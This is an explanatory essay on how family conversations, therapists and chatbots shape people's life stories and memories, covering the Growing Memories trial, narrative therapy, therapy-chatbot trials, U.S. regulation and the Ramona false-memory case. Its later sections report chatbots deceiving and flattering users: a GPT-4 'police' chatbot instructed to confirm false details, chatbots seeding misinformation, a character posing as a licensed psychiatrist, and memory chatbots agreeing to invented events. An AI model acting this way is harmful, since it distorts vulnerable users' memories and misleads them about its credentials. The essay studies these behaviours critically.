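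Reese reports that the coached mothers were still reminiscing more elaboratively when their children were 11. Ninety-three of the children took part in a follow-up at age 15, led by the clinical psychologist Claire Mitchell, and described turning points in their lives, such as their parents' divorce or an episode of cyberbullying. In *Narrative identity and wellbeing in mid-adolescence*, Mitchell (2021) found more causal coherence in the stories of teenagers whose mothers had been coached, which means that they made more connections between past events and who they were now. For example, a boy might explain that he started looking after his little brother the year his parents divorced and has been the organised one ever since, rather than say only that the divorce was horrible.

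Teenagers in the coached group also reported fewer emotional problems. Marshall and Reese (2022), in *Growing Memories*, followed up 94 of the original children at age 21. The coached group again had higher causal coherence, as well as higher self-esteem and fewer symptoms of depression, even after the researchers took personality traits into account.

These results are striking for about 45 minutes of coaching, but they don't show that better stories made the children happier. If better stories had improved emotional health at 15, Mitchell should have been able to trace the benefit through the stories' coherence, and she could not. The mothers may have improved their children's stories and wellbeing by separate routes. In Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Sharing memories sets children on path to better well-being* (2022), Reese suggests that the conversations also teach children to discuss past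 feelings when they are calmer. A warmer relationship between mother and child might explain the benefit equally well.

Other evidence on coherence and wellbeing is mixed. In a separate group of teenagers with an average age of 16, Mitchell found fewer depressive symptoms among those whose stories had more causal coherence. Chen (2011) suggests that the association may be reversed in early adolescence. Perhaps a 12-year-old can explain how a divorce changed her before she has learned to cope with the pain.

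The trial is also small, and it covers only English-speaking families from one part of New Zealand, with children who had no known language or developmental disability. Reese designed it to test a theory she had helped propose. She registered it twenty years after it began, so the registry can't show which results at 15 the researchers had planned to report. It lists measures of emotional, peer and conduct problems, depression, life satisfaction and self-esteem. With this many measures, a few may differ between groups by chance. The advantage in causal coherence is harder to dismiss because it appeared at both 15 and 21, although mostly in the same people.

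A story about one turning point is also much less than a life story. Habermas and Reese cite research in which the coherence of life stories rose steeply between the ages of 9 and 15, while stories about single events improved only moderately. Once the researchers allowed for age, children who told one kind of story well were no more likely to tell the other kind well. Maya could therefore become very good at telling the dog story without getting better at telling her life story.

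A score for causal coherence also does not depend on whether the explanation is right. A teenager might say, "My father left because I was a difficult child, and I've tried not to bother anyone since." He has connected his past to his present very clearly, and he may well have got the explanation from his family.

### When the family's version stops fitting

In *The co-authored self*, the psychologist Kate McLean (2016) argues that people develop a narrative identity largely through the stories they hear, tell jointly and share with their families. She calls the wider set of stories around a person their narrative ecology. McLean thinks family stories can define people in ways that both support and constrain them, because people form their identities in collaboration with this ecology.

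By the time Maya is ten, her mother might have told the dog story at every birthday and given it the moral that Maya has always stood up for herself. That could help Maya when a classmate bullies her. But her mother could just as easily have told it as a story about how Maya makes a fuss about everything. A girl who has heard that version thirty times may hesitate to complain even when she has good reason to. Both versions keep to the facts about the dog, so it would be hard to choose between them using Schechtman's reality constraint.

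According to the notes to an interview with McLean on the podcast How to Share Your Stories, such a child may enter adulthood with more confidence if the stories her parents tell still fit how she sees herself as she grows up. Otherwise, she and her parents can come into conflict, and her development may falter.

Parents also pass on their culture's expectations. Habermas and Reese use the term "life script" for the sequence of events a culture expects in a life and the ages at which they are supposed to happen. A mother who keeps asking her 30-year-old daughter when she will settle down is measuring her against such a script. Master narratives, which have their own section in McLean's book, can therefore reach a child through people who love her.

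McLean's claim that family stories define people could be causal (the stories shape who people become) or constitutive (the stories are part of who people are). The trial supports a causal version, since coaching the mothers changed how their children described turning points more than a decade later. It doesn't settle whether the story a mother now tells about her adult daughter is part of who the daughter is.

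Parents are co-authors of a child's life story long before the relationship is reciprocal in all three senses. At two, Maya can contribute "sammich", but she can't hold her mother to account for how she tells the rest. At 19, she can object that any two-year-old would have cried. Her mother may resist, because the story of the difficult child is also the story of the patient mother who coped with her. By then both have a stake in the story, and each can challenge what the other says about her.

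### Attentive and distracted listeners

As children grow up, they tell more of their stories to friends, many of whom were not there when the events happened. The psychologist Monisha Pasupathi and her colleagues have run experiments on how much such a listener contributes simply by paying attention.

Pasupathi and Rich (2005), in *Inattentive listening undermines self-verification in personal storytelling*, studied whether friends supported or undermined speakers' beliefs about themselves. In one study, speakers saw themselves as interested in an activity, and in the other they thought an event was typical of them. Distracted friends tended to undermine these beliefs, but friends who disagreed did not. For example, a student who tells a friend that she found a puzzle absorbing may become less sure of this if the friend keeps looking away, but keep her view if the friend replies that it sounds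 dull.

Pasupathi and Rich conclude that responsiveness may matter more than agreement. A likely reason is that a friend who disagrees has at least taken in what the speaker said and given her something to answer. Their conclusion fits Baylis's equilibrium constraint, which requires uptake rather than approval. But the experiments can't establish that constraint, because they concern what speakers believe about themselves rather than who they are.

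Listeners also affect how much meaning a speaker finds in an event. In three studies with 220 late adolescents and young adults, Pasupathi and Hoyt (2009, *The Development Of Narrative Identity*) found that people's accounts of everyday experiences were more interpretive when they were talking to responsive friends. A woman telling a distracted friend about her day at work may describe what happened but never get to why it bothered her.

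It is less clear how long such effects last. In another experiment, speakers with attentive listeners recalled more during the conversation, but about four weeks later they remembered no more than speakers whose listeners had been distracted. A single conversation with an inattentive friend probably does little lasting harm, but parents who rarely listen might do more, since a child keeps bringing them her stories for years.

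### What a chatbot could supply

The experiments on listeners are good evidence that attention matters, and a chatbot can show at least the outward signs of it. It replies to every message, usually to the point, and shows no sign of distraction. It may not really be attending to anyone, but people are often poor at telling whether a listener is paying attention, so the responses a speaker gets may matter more than what goes on in the listener's mind. The experiments don't settle this, because the listeners were friends whose interest presumably meant something to the speaker. Someone who knows that a program produced the reply may give it less weight.

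A shared past may not be essential, since Leyva reports similar results when a researcher takes the mother's place in elaborative conversations with children. But the partner still needs to know something about the event. Maya's mother could mention the big wet dog because she had seen it, whereas a chatbot, even one with persistent memory, would have to be told about it or guess. Guessing is risky because, as *Parent–Child Reminiscing about Past Pain as a Preparatory Technique* reports, young children are highly suggestible and their memories are particularly vulnerable to distortion. If a chatbot asked Maya whether the dog had knocked her over, she might come to remember that it had.

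Neither the trial nor the listener experiments tested whether it helps to talk to someone who remembers the event differently. Pasupathi and Rich showed only that a friend's disagreement is less damaging than a friend's distraction. The argument that a different memory helps rests on ordinary family life. If Maya's father remembers that she was holding the sandwich out to the dog, then the dog didn't steal it, and her mother's moral no longer follows. A chatbot, like the guest at Nadia's dinner, has no memory of the event, so it could offer only another interpretation, and only if it didn't simply agree with the user.

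It is harder to judge how much years of repetition matter, because the coached mothers were still using the style more than eight years after their last lesson. Their children's advantage at 21 may come from conversations in the toddler years, from the many that followed, or from both. A chatbot could ask a child about her day every evening for ten years if the company kept it running and the family kept using it.

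The researchers who took the mother's place had no lasting stake in the children's lives, and the children did not help them make sense of their own. Children can apparently learn to recall and narrate events with such a partner, so a chatbot's lack of reciprocity doesn't rule it out as a teacher. The benefits to wellbeing may depend more on who the partner is. In the trial, the partner was always the child's own primary caregiver, and at 15 the coherence of the stories did not explain why the coached group had fewer emotional problems. If the mother's affection explains the difference, a chatbot that asked the right questions might teach a child to tell stories well without making the child happier.

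## Therapists who help clients retell their lives

Like the researchers who stood in for the children's mothers, a therapist has no lasting place in the lives she talks about. Her client pays her and tells her a great deal about his father, whom she never meets, while she says little about her own. Even so, a few months of conversation may change how the client understands his whole past, and some therapists make this the goal of treatment.

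### Separating the problem from the person

Michael White in Australia and David Epston in New Zealand developed narrative therapy. In an abstract for Friedrich-Alexander-Universität's *Workshop on AI & Mental Health* (2025), Benedetta Cogo summarises it as helping people narrate their lives more skilfully, so that they can reframe and re-author the stories they tell about themselves. The method assumes that people in distress often get stuck in a story in which the problem explains everything about them.

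*Reframe Your Life Story* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the therapist's work into stages, drawing on White and Epston's 1990 book and White's later writing. Its example is a single mother who sees her disability and her life as a hopeless burden. By the end she recognises her resilience in getting through hardship, and her life seems to have a purpose again.

The therapist first makes it safe to talk, because a client who feels hurried may stop trusting her. She then helps the client talk about the problem as something separate from herself, which narrative therapists call externalising. If the mother says, "I'm a burden on my son," the therapist might ask what she would call that feeling, and the mother might settle on "the Weight". The therapist can then ask when the Weight is heaviest, what it stops her from doing and whether she agrees with it. Once the problem has a name,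 the mother can object to it instead of seeing herself as the problem and apologising.

Next, the therapist listens for events that the dominant story leaves out. Perhaps the mother mentions in passing that she argued with her son's school for a month until it moved parents' evening to a room she could reach. This hardly counts in a story about a burden, but the therapist asks about it at length, including how she prepared and what she told herself when the school first refused.

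One such event could be a fluke, so the therapist asks when else the mother has done something similar and what she might do next. The occasions she remembers begin to form an alternative story about a woman who is good at getting past obstacles. Narrative therapists also recruit witnesses to the new story. The therapist might ask who would be least surprised to hear about the school, or invite a friend to listen and then describe what struck the friend most. In the final stage that Feng and colleagues describe, the therapist reconnects clients with people who matter to them. This makes sense if Baylis is right that a self-narrative needs uptake, since the mother will live with her new story among people who remember the old one.

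Like the guest at Nadia's dinner, this therapist has supplied no events. But she asks questions week after week with a direction in mind, so she can have a great deal of influence even when every fact comes from the client. (A therapist who also supplies facts can do far more harm, even implanting memories of things that never happened.) As with the two versions of Maya's dog story, we can't tell from the facts alone that the mother's second story is better.

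Externalising may also give some people an excuse, as when a man says that "the Temper" hit his wife. His therapist can keep the responsibility with him by asking what he is going to do about the Temper, but the technique doesn't guarantee that she will. Feng and colleagues themselves warn that externalising a problem at the wrong moment may hold a client back.

### Forty-seven clients who wrote after every session

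Clients may tell better stories after therapy simply because they feel better. To find out which change comes first, researchers need many stories from the same people during therapy. In *Living into the story*, the psychologist Jonathan Adler (2012) analysed nearly 600 narratives by 47 adults. They wrote one before psychotherapy and another after every session, over 12 assessment points, and completed a measure of mental health each time.

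In Adler's study, researchers coded the narratives for agency and coherence. Agency is roughly how much the narrator acts on purpose and influences what happens to her, and coherence is how well the parts of the story fit together. A client who writes "My therapist told me to ring my brother, so I did" shows less agency than one who writes "I decided it was time to ring my brother", although both rang him.

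Agency in clients' stories increased over the course of therapy, but coherence did not. Clients whose stories gained agency also tended to improve in mental health, and in time-lagged statistical models the change in agency came first. This order held regardless of clients' demographics, personality traits and ego development, a measure of how complexly a person makes sense of experience.

Even if agency rises before mental health improves, it may not be the cause. Growing trust in a therapist, for example, might lead a client to write with more agency one week and report better mental health the next. All 47 people were in therapy, so the study can't show that therapy produced the rise in agency either. *The development of narrative identity in the psychodynamic treatment of avoidant personality disorder*, a case study of a single patient, points out that Adler's clients were writing evaluations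 of their sessions, which may give a more filtered picture than transcripts would. They were also writing about the present, whereas most research on coherence uses accounts of the past, and this may be why coherence didn't rise. The case study used transcripts and life-story interviews, and the patient's agency and coherence both increased.

Still, Adler's result counts against the idea that therapy helps mainly by making a client's story more coherent, and it fits Mitchell's findings on coherence in the Growing Memories trial.

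If agency is what matters, a therapist has a reason to hold back even good interpretations. When the mother works out for herself that she is good at getting past obstacles, working it out becomes part of her story, whereas hearing it from the therapist in the first session is only a compliment. A chatbot that gives a polished interpretation within seconds could have the same drawback, though Adler did not compare different ways of arriving at a story.

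### What makes a paid listener acceptable

Therapy is one-sided by design. If a therapist spent half the session on her own divorce, her client would be right to complain. Professional duties therefore have to serve some of the purposes that mutual involvement serves between friends.

A therapist's training gives clients some reason to expect that her questions will help. Confidentiality also lets a mother try out the thought that she never wanted children, without her children hearing of it. Therapists have a professional duty to protect that confidentiality, and in Illinois they have a legal one too. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) makes a licensed professional's records and communications with clients confidential, except where the state's mental health confidentiality law requires disclosure.

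Professional codes also generally restrict dual relationships, such as a therapist employing her own client. Such a therapist has a stake in whether her client comes to see himself as overworked or lazy, and she might steer him towards the version that suits her. Friends and relatives nearly always have similar stakes. We put up with this partly because they know us so well, and partly because we can argue with them on equal terms.

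Supervision gives therapists an outside check that the relatives of someone with advanced dementia often lack. A supervisor who hears about several of a therapist's clients may notice that they all seem to be coming to describe their mothers in the same way. If therapy goes badly wrong, the client can complain to a licensing board or sue.

Payment makes some of this easier. The client owes the therapist only her fee, so he needn't ask about her holiday or worry that he is boring her. But a therapist earns more from a client who never gets better, which is one reason a planned ending matters. Client and therapist should be working towards the point where he can continue the story without her. AI companies may also profit from long use, and they don't have to plan for users to leave.

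These duties give a client grounds for trusting a therapist who will never tell him her own life story, though they don't ensure that she is any good. It is therefore useful to ask which of these duties somebody would carry out on a chatbot's behalf.

### What the trials of therapy chatbots measured

Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built on model conversations between therapists and patients. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested it on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). Some could use Therabot, with daily prompts for the first four weeks, while the others waited for access. Users improved more than the waiting group in all three conditions. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026)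 gives average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders.

Participants also rated their therapeutic alliance with Therabot, their sense of working together with it, about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with human therapists. But the comparison group was on a waiting list and got nothing, so the trial couldn't separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of having something attentive to write to every day. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as participants expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate responses from Therabot 13 times.

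In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with a chatbot, to face-to-face group therapy or to a waiting list. The chatbot reduced anxiety by about two points more than either alternative, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. It also improved wellbeing more than either, but made no difference to symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

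According to Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants*, average anxiety in the chatbot group fell only from 7.27 to 6.28, while it rose in the other two groups. About half of the chatbot's advantage therefore came from other students getting worse. The difference in depression was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other variables. The therapy groups had about twenty members each and met once a week, which left little time for each person's life story, so the trial doesn't show how the chatbot would compare with a therapist who listens to one person for an hour.

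However, averages can hide large changes in people who started out worse. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* reports on a trial with the same three conditions and gives separate results for students whose anxiety was in the clinical range at the start. Afterwards, 56.5% of those who used the chatbot no longer met the cutoff, compared with 10.4% of those in group therapy.

The lead author, Anat Shoshani, is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the chatbot, according to HCPLive, which is a reason to want an independent replication. The researchers excluded students with suicidal thoughts and warned, as reported on EurekAlert!, that AI is no substitute for human psychological treatment. As in the Therabot trial, people could step in when needed. Kai.ai has a human support team on call around the clock, and the system alerts the team when a user seems to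 be in acute distress.

Other results are weaker. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) pooled earlier trials of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It found a small to moderate benefit for depression across ten studies and practically none for anxiety across eight. Kuta and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a specially trained therapy chatbot with an ordinary one built on GPT-4o and with no chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly in depression or anxiety. The study was a small pilot with people who were not seeking treatment, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

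Both large trials measured success with questionnaires about symptoms and wellbeing. A student's anxiety score could fall by the same amount whether she came to see herself differently or learned a breathing exercise and kept the same self-narrative.

### A chatbot that follows White and Epston

Feng and colleagues examined what people said about themselves. They built a program called Interactive Narrative Therapist (INT) around GPT-4o. Before each reply, GPT-4o classifies which stage of narrative therapy the conversation has reached and how probing a question the client is ready for. The program then retrieves five replies by expert therapists that suit the situation, and GPT-4o writes a new reply in their style.

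The researchers randomly assigned 200 people, mostly college students, to INT, a stripped-down version of it or one of seven ordinary language models instructed to act as a narrative therapist. Participants discussed a personal difficulty for at least half an hour without knowing which system they had. They found INT about as reassuring as the best ordinary models, but rated it 3.42 out of 5 for helping them uncover an alternative story, compared with 2.56 for the best ordinary model. So the ordinary models were better at comforting people than at helping them tell a different story. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

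Two trained coders also read a sample of the conversations for "innovative moments", in which clients contradict the story dominated by their problem. In an early one, a woman whose partner's violence had made her afraid to go out might mention that she has been to the cinema. In a more advanced one, a client contrasts who she used to be with who she is now. Earlier psychotherapy research found that clients who progress from the first kind to the second tend to do better.

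With INT, clients' talk about how they had changed made up 9.7% of all the words in the conversation, compared with 5.8% with GPT-4o alone. The total includes the chatbot's own words, so shorter replies raise the percentage. In a follow-up with 30 people, INT's replies averaged 66 words and GPT-4o's 113, so INT would have scored higher even if clients had said the same things. Shorter replies can't be the whole explanation, though, because they should also have raised the share of early moments, which stayed about the same.

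So there is some evidence that a chatbot can change the story a person tells while talking to it. But Feng and colleagues did not measure symptoms or check whether participants still told the new story a week later, and they say longer studies must establish whether these changes improve wellbeing. Some participants may have noticed what sort of answer the questions were leading to. This problem was worse when the researchers used GPT-4o to simulate 260 clients. The simulated clients were too compliant, and some ordinary models that did well with them did much worse with real people. To settle whether AI-delivered narrative therapy works, researchers would have to follow people's stories and mental health together over months, as Adler did.

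### Which duties the law now imposes

The Illinois Act, which took effect on 1 August 2025, allows therapists some uses of AI, although the state regulator's announcement, IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), describes it as a ban. A licensed professional must conduct any therapy offered to the public, including therapy offered through AI on the internet. That professional may use AI for scheduling, billing and preparing notes, as long as she remains fully responsible for its output. If the AI works from recorded or transcribed sessions, she needs the client's written consent, which the client can withdraw. Agreeing to general terms and conditions doesn't count as consent.

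The therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect clients' emotions or communicate with them therapeutically. The Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes interacting with clients to understand or reflect their "thoughts, emotions, or experiences", which covers most of what a narrative therapist does. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

The Illinois General Assembly exempted religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A priest or a fellow recovering alcoholic can therefore keep helping people make sense of their lives without a licence. It is less clear whether the Act applies when someone confides in a general-purpose chatbot that nobody advertises as a therapist. The Act defines therapy by its purpose of treating or improving mental health, and a company could argue that its product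 has no such purpose. The user may also assume that the conversation is as private as one with a therapist, but the Act's confidentiality rule covers only licensed professionals.

Sheppard's *AI In Psychotherapy* (2026) shows that the rules vary among other American states. Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont also require therapy to come from a qualified professional. Nevada bars companies from making mental health chatbots available, while Utah allows them if they disclose that they are AI. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a ban on chatbot psychotherapy on 30 September 2026 because he thought it too broad, but he invited a narrower bill. Colorado's law has been in force since August 2026. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI*, it lets an AI system communicate therapeutically with a client if the therapist takes part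 in the conversation in real time.

Regulators have also begun to use older laws. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, whose service lets users talk to invented characters. National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026) recounts the allegation that one character, Emilie, told an investigator she was a licensed psychiatrist and gave him an invalid licence number. Families have also sued. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the parties settled five lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and severe mental health crises. A company can therefore face legal consequences for what its chatbot tells people, although a settlement establishes no general duty of care.

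Most of these laws apply only when someone offers or advertises therapy, so they don't cover many conversations in which people use a chatbot as a therapist. In another abstract for the workshop at Friedrich-Alexander-Universität, Beşir Özgür Nayır identifies a similar gap in Europe, where general-purpose chatbots fall outside both the EU's rules on medical devices and the high-risk category of its AI Act.

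Some states have started to regulate how chatbots talk to users, whatever companies call their products. New York already requires chatbots to tell users that they are not human and to refer people who may harm themselves to crisis services (Chatlani, 2026, *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm*). From 1 January 2027, the state will also prohibit companion chatbots from flattering users under 18, encouraging them to keep secrets or suggesting that their relationship with the chatbot is real (Associated Press, 2026, *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, warns that it will be hard to distinguish ordinary responsiveness from banned behaviour.

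## Suggested memories: the Ramona case and experiments with chatbots

In May 1994, a jury in Napa, California, awarded $500,000 to Gary Ramona, a winery executive who had sued the people who treated his daughter Holly, though he had never been a client himself. While in their care, Holly had come to believe that he sexually abused her as a child. Ramona denied it and accused those who treated her of planting the memories. Holly testified in their defence.

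### From uncertain images to certain memories

Holly Ramona was a 19-year-old student when she began treatment for bulimia and depression in September 1989 with Marche Isabella, a marriage, family and child counsellor. The fullest account of what followed is Ortega's opinion in *Ramona v. Superior Court* (1997), which a California appeal court issued in a later lawsuit between Holly and her father. Before the first session, Isabella told Holly's mother, Stephanie, that up to 80% of people with eating disorders had suffered sexual abuse, and Stephanie asked Holly whether her father had abused her. Isabella also asked about abuse at the first session, and gave a similar figure for her own patients. Holly did not say either time that anyone had abused her. Some weeks later she joined a therapy group for women with eating disorders, some of whom had suffered abuse.

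During the Christmas holidays, her father gave her a look that disturbed her. Soon afterwards she began to have flashbacks in which he touched her sexually when she was between five and eight. She compared them to freeze frames, with nothing before or after. In some she could see her own face. The court thought this set them apart from ordinary memories, although people quite often see themselves from the outside when they remember real events.

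Holly didn't know whether the flashbacks were memories. A woman from the group told her that an interview under sodium amytal, a sedative with a reputation as a truth serum, had confirmed her own abuse. Isabella assured Holly that only people with special training could lie under the drug, and Holly asked for the same interview. Isabella and a psychiatrist, Richard Rose, questioned her under the drug in hospital in March 1990, and nobody recorded the interview.

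According to Holly's later testimony, the only new incident she recalled under the drug was that her grandmother's brothers had raped her grandmother, and nobody present knew whether that was true. The interview mainly changed how certain she was. She still had doubts when she heard what she had said, but Isabella, Rose, her mother and a nurse assured her that she hadn't lied, and she became convinced that her father had molested her. She confronted him, her parents divorced, and he lost his job.

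### What the jury decided and what it left open

The Los Angeles Times' *Father Wins Suit in 'False Memory' Case* reports that the jury ruled that the therapists "implanted" false memories. The jury foreman, Thomas Dudum, described a narrower finding in the Los Angeles Times' *Memory Verdict Has Therapists Rethinking* (1994). The jurors were unsure whether Gary Ramona had molested his daughter, but they thought the therapists had reinforced memories that were most likely false, and that the treatment had concentrated on these memories while her bulimia got worse. They found Isabella, Rose and the hospital negligent by ten votes to two. Dudum stressed that they did not think either therapist had acted maliciously (Roanoke Times, 1994).

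Reinforcing a memory is different from implanting one. According to the foreman, Holly supplied the images herself, and the therapists interpreted them confidently. Interpreting is an ordinary part of a co-author's work, and the jury objected to how carelessly the therapists did it.

Holly and her therapists rejected even this. In the Los Angeles Times' *Woman Testifies on Fear Raised by Memory of Abuse*, she denies that either of them helped her manufacture anything, and recalls that Isabella advised her to hold off when she wanted to confront her father. The Los Angeles Times' *Verdict Heats Up Memory Debate* (1994) reported that she still had no doubts after the verdict and credited the memories with helping her control her eating binges and depression. Isabella's lawyer argued that the memories surfaced at college because Holly was finally away from her father and in a safe place, which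 would explain their timing just as well as suggestion does.

Accounts also differ on who first mentioned abuse. In *Spectral Evidence The Ramona Case*, a review of Moira Johnston's book about the trial, Frederick (1998) notes that Stephanie remembered Isabella raising the subject, while Isabella remembered Stephanie asking whether Holly might have been abused.

Holly had also sued her father. In 1997 the appeal court barred her from testifying in that case because it could not rule out that the amytal interview had contaminated her memories, including some that came to her two years later. There was no other substantial evidence of abuse, so her claim failed. The judges declined to decide whether people can repress memories of childhood abuse and later recover them accurately. Neither the verdict nor the appeal established whether the abuse happened.

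### How suggestion works

Suggestion can work because people partly reconstruct a memory each time they recall it, using whatever information is available. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people who had watched a film of a car accident gave markedly different estimates of speed depending on the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "contacted". *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) summarises this research before reporting a new experiment.

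People also lose track of where a detail came from, which psychologists call a source monitoring error. Suppose Nadia's husband says she must have been wearing her red coat when she got lost in the railway station, and she pictures the coat. A year later the picture comes to mind easily, but she has forgotten the conversation, so she mistakes it for something she saw at the time.

Repetition makes this more likely because it makes the picture familiar, and familiar things feel true. Imagining the scene does too, because it adds colours and sounds like those in real memories. People also have less reason to question a suggestion from someone with authority.

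Holly Ramona's treatment involved most of these. She heard the statistic about eating disorders from a professional and listened to other women's accounts of abuse. She then underwent a medical procedure using sodium amytal, which in Ortega's view gained an "aura of reliability" from the hospital setting and from Isabella's assurances. Martin Orne, a psychiatrist who testified as an expert for her father, said that people under the drug respond to subtle cues and may fill gaps in their memory with fiction that they come to believe. Holly's own expert accepted that the drug increases the risk of contamination.

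This is a good explanation of how false memories could have arisen, but it can't show that they did. A woman who had been abused might also hear the statistic, join the group and need reassurance before she could believe her memories.

### Lost in the mall

The best-known attempt to create a memory of a whole childhood event is the "lost in the mall" study, which Loftus helped design. Researchers gave adults a made-up account, supposedly from a relative, of getting lost in a shopping mall as small children, and asked what they remembered about it. According to Chan and colleagues, 25% came to report a false memory of getting lost. When Murphy and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with a larger sample, 35% did.

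Other researchers have tried to implant different events. Scoboria and colleagues applied one set of scoring rules to eight such studies, with a total of 423 participants. They classified 30.4% of cases as false memories, and in another 23% participants accepted to some degree that the event had happened. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when researchers included details about the participant's life in the suggestion, had the participant imagine the event, and showed no photograph of it.

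Applying these percentages to cases like Holly Ramona's is risky. Small children often get lost in shops, so some participants may have been remembering a real occasion, and even those who weren't had little reason to resist the idea. A suggestion that a parent had sexually abused them for years would be much harder to accept. The percentages also depend on what researchers count. If they count participants who merely accepted the event along with those who had false memories, they can claim that suggestion works on more than half of people.

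The false story in the mall study also seemed to come from a relative, who would have telling rights because she had been there. A therapist has no such rights over her client's childhood, which might make her less persuasive. But she has professional authority and many more hours with the client, who wants to know why she is unwell. So the rate of false memories in therapy could be lower or higher than in the laboratory. The experiments do show that some people can come to remember a childhood event that never happened. Loftus gave a written declaration on Gary Ramona's side in the later lawsuit, but a rate for groups of volunteers can't settle whether one woman's memories were false.

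### A chatbot as police interviewer

Loftus also co-authored a study by Chan and colleagues of whether a chatbot could distort what a witness remembers. The researchers showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery, then randomly divided them into four equal groups.

One group had no interview. Another filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these asked about a security camera outside the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The third group answered the same questions from a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The fourth group's chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and commented on each answer. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to a police chatbot.

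The GPT-4 chatbot was instructed to endorse the false details. If a participant agreed that there was a camera where the robbers left their car, the chatbot confirmed it, explained why the camera might have filmed the car and praised the participant's attention. It also contradicted people who were right. None of the robbers had a tattoo, but when one participant wasn't sure that any of them did, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen one.

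All four groups then answered 25 questions about the video, and again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people in each group reported as true.

| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is the average share of false details accepted by people who talked to the GPT-4 chatbot (1.82 out of five). The paper sometimes wrongly describes it as the share of people the chatbot misled.

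Chatting by itself made little difference, since the scripted chatbot did not create significantly more false memories than the survey. The GPT-4 chatbot created significantly more than either, and unlike the scripted one, it commented on every answer. Its comments resemble the reassurance that people around Holly gave her when she had doubts after the amytal interview.

At first, the GPT-4 group had more than three times as many false memories as the group without an interview. A week later, it had less than twice as many, because the group without an interview had partly caught up. No interviewer had asked them misleading questions, but the follow-up questions they answered on the first day asked about things like the tattoo and may have given them the idea. The GPT-4 group was still more confident in its false memories than the group without an interview.

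The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when someone instructs it to mislead, but not how often an ordinary chatbot would suggest false details. It also used GPT-4, which is now an old model. The participants were remembering a stranger's robbery, in which they had no stake. They might have defended memories of their own families more firmly, or been more eager for an explanation.

### False details in other conversations

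Chatbots can mislead people more subtly than in a police interview. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that slip small pieces of misinformation into a conversation. The 180 participants first read an article, and the misinformation increased their false memories of it. It also made them less confident in their true memories, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*. In the robbery experiment, confidence in true memories had stayed about the same.

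PsyPost notes that the researchers tested memory straight away and that the article had no particular personal relevance for participants. Participants also had only one source, whereas in everyday life people can check what they hear against others. But someone who talks to a chatbot about a private quarrel may have no other source, so in this respect the experiment may be closer to life-story conversations than to reading the news.

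Pictures can have a similar effect. In a related experiment described by the MIT Media Lab, people saw a set of images, and some later saw versions that AI had altered. Those who watched AI-generated videos of the altered images had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again. A company that animates old family photographs could therefore change what its customers remember of their childhoods, even if the company's only aim was to please them.

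Chatbots that remember their users could also reinforce false memories by claiming to recall them. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for such chatbots, includes questions about things that never happened. A tester might ask, "Do you remember how I stood up to my father at the wedding?" when no earlier conversation mentioned a wedding. The chatbot should reply that it has no record of this, but a sycophantic one may agree and add details. The tests cover only the chatbot's replies, so they don't show whether a user would come to believe the scene happened. A user who made it up as a test wouldn't, but one who already half believed it might take the reply as confirmation from someone she had told at the time.

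### Comparing a chatbot with a human interviewer

Chan and colleagues' experiment had no human interviewer, so it can't show that AI is a more dangerous interviewer than a person. A police officer who followed the same instructions might have created fewer, more or the same number of false memories. If a headline says that a chatbot "triples" false memories, the comparison is only with not being interviewed at all.

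The chatbot's 36.4% is not comparable to the 35% from the mall study, because the first is a share of small details from a video that people had just watched and the second is a share of people who reported a whole event from childhood.

Chan and colleagues cite one study with a human comparison. A social robot gave people false information before a memory test and influenced their answers about as much as other people did. Participants took in 77% of the false words. But these words had no personal significance, so the study is weak evidence about what happens when people discuss their own lives with a chatbot.

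A better test would have participants type to an interviewer about an event from their own past. A person would write the replies to some participants and a model would write the replies to others, both following the same instructions. The researchers would also need to vary whether participants thought they were talking to a person or a chatbot. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a chatbot's influence came from its wording or from participants' belief that machines are impartial.

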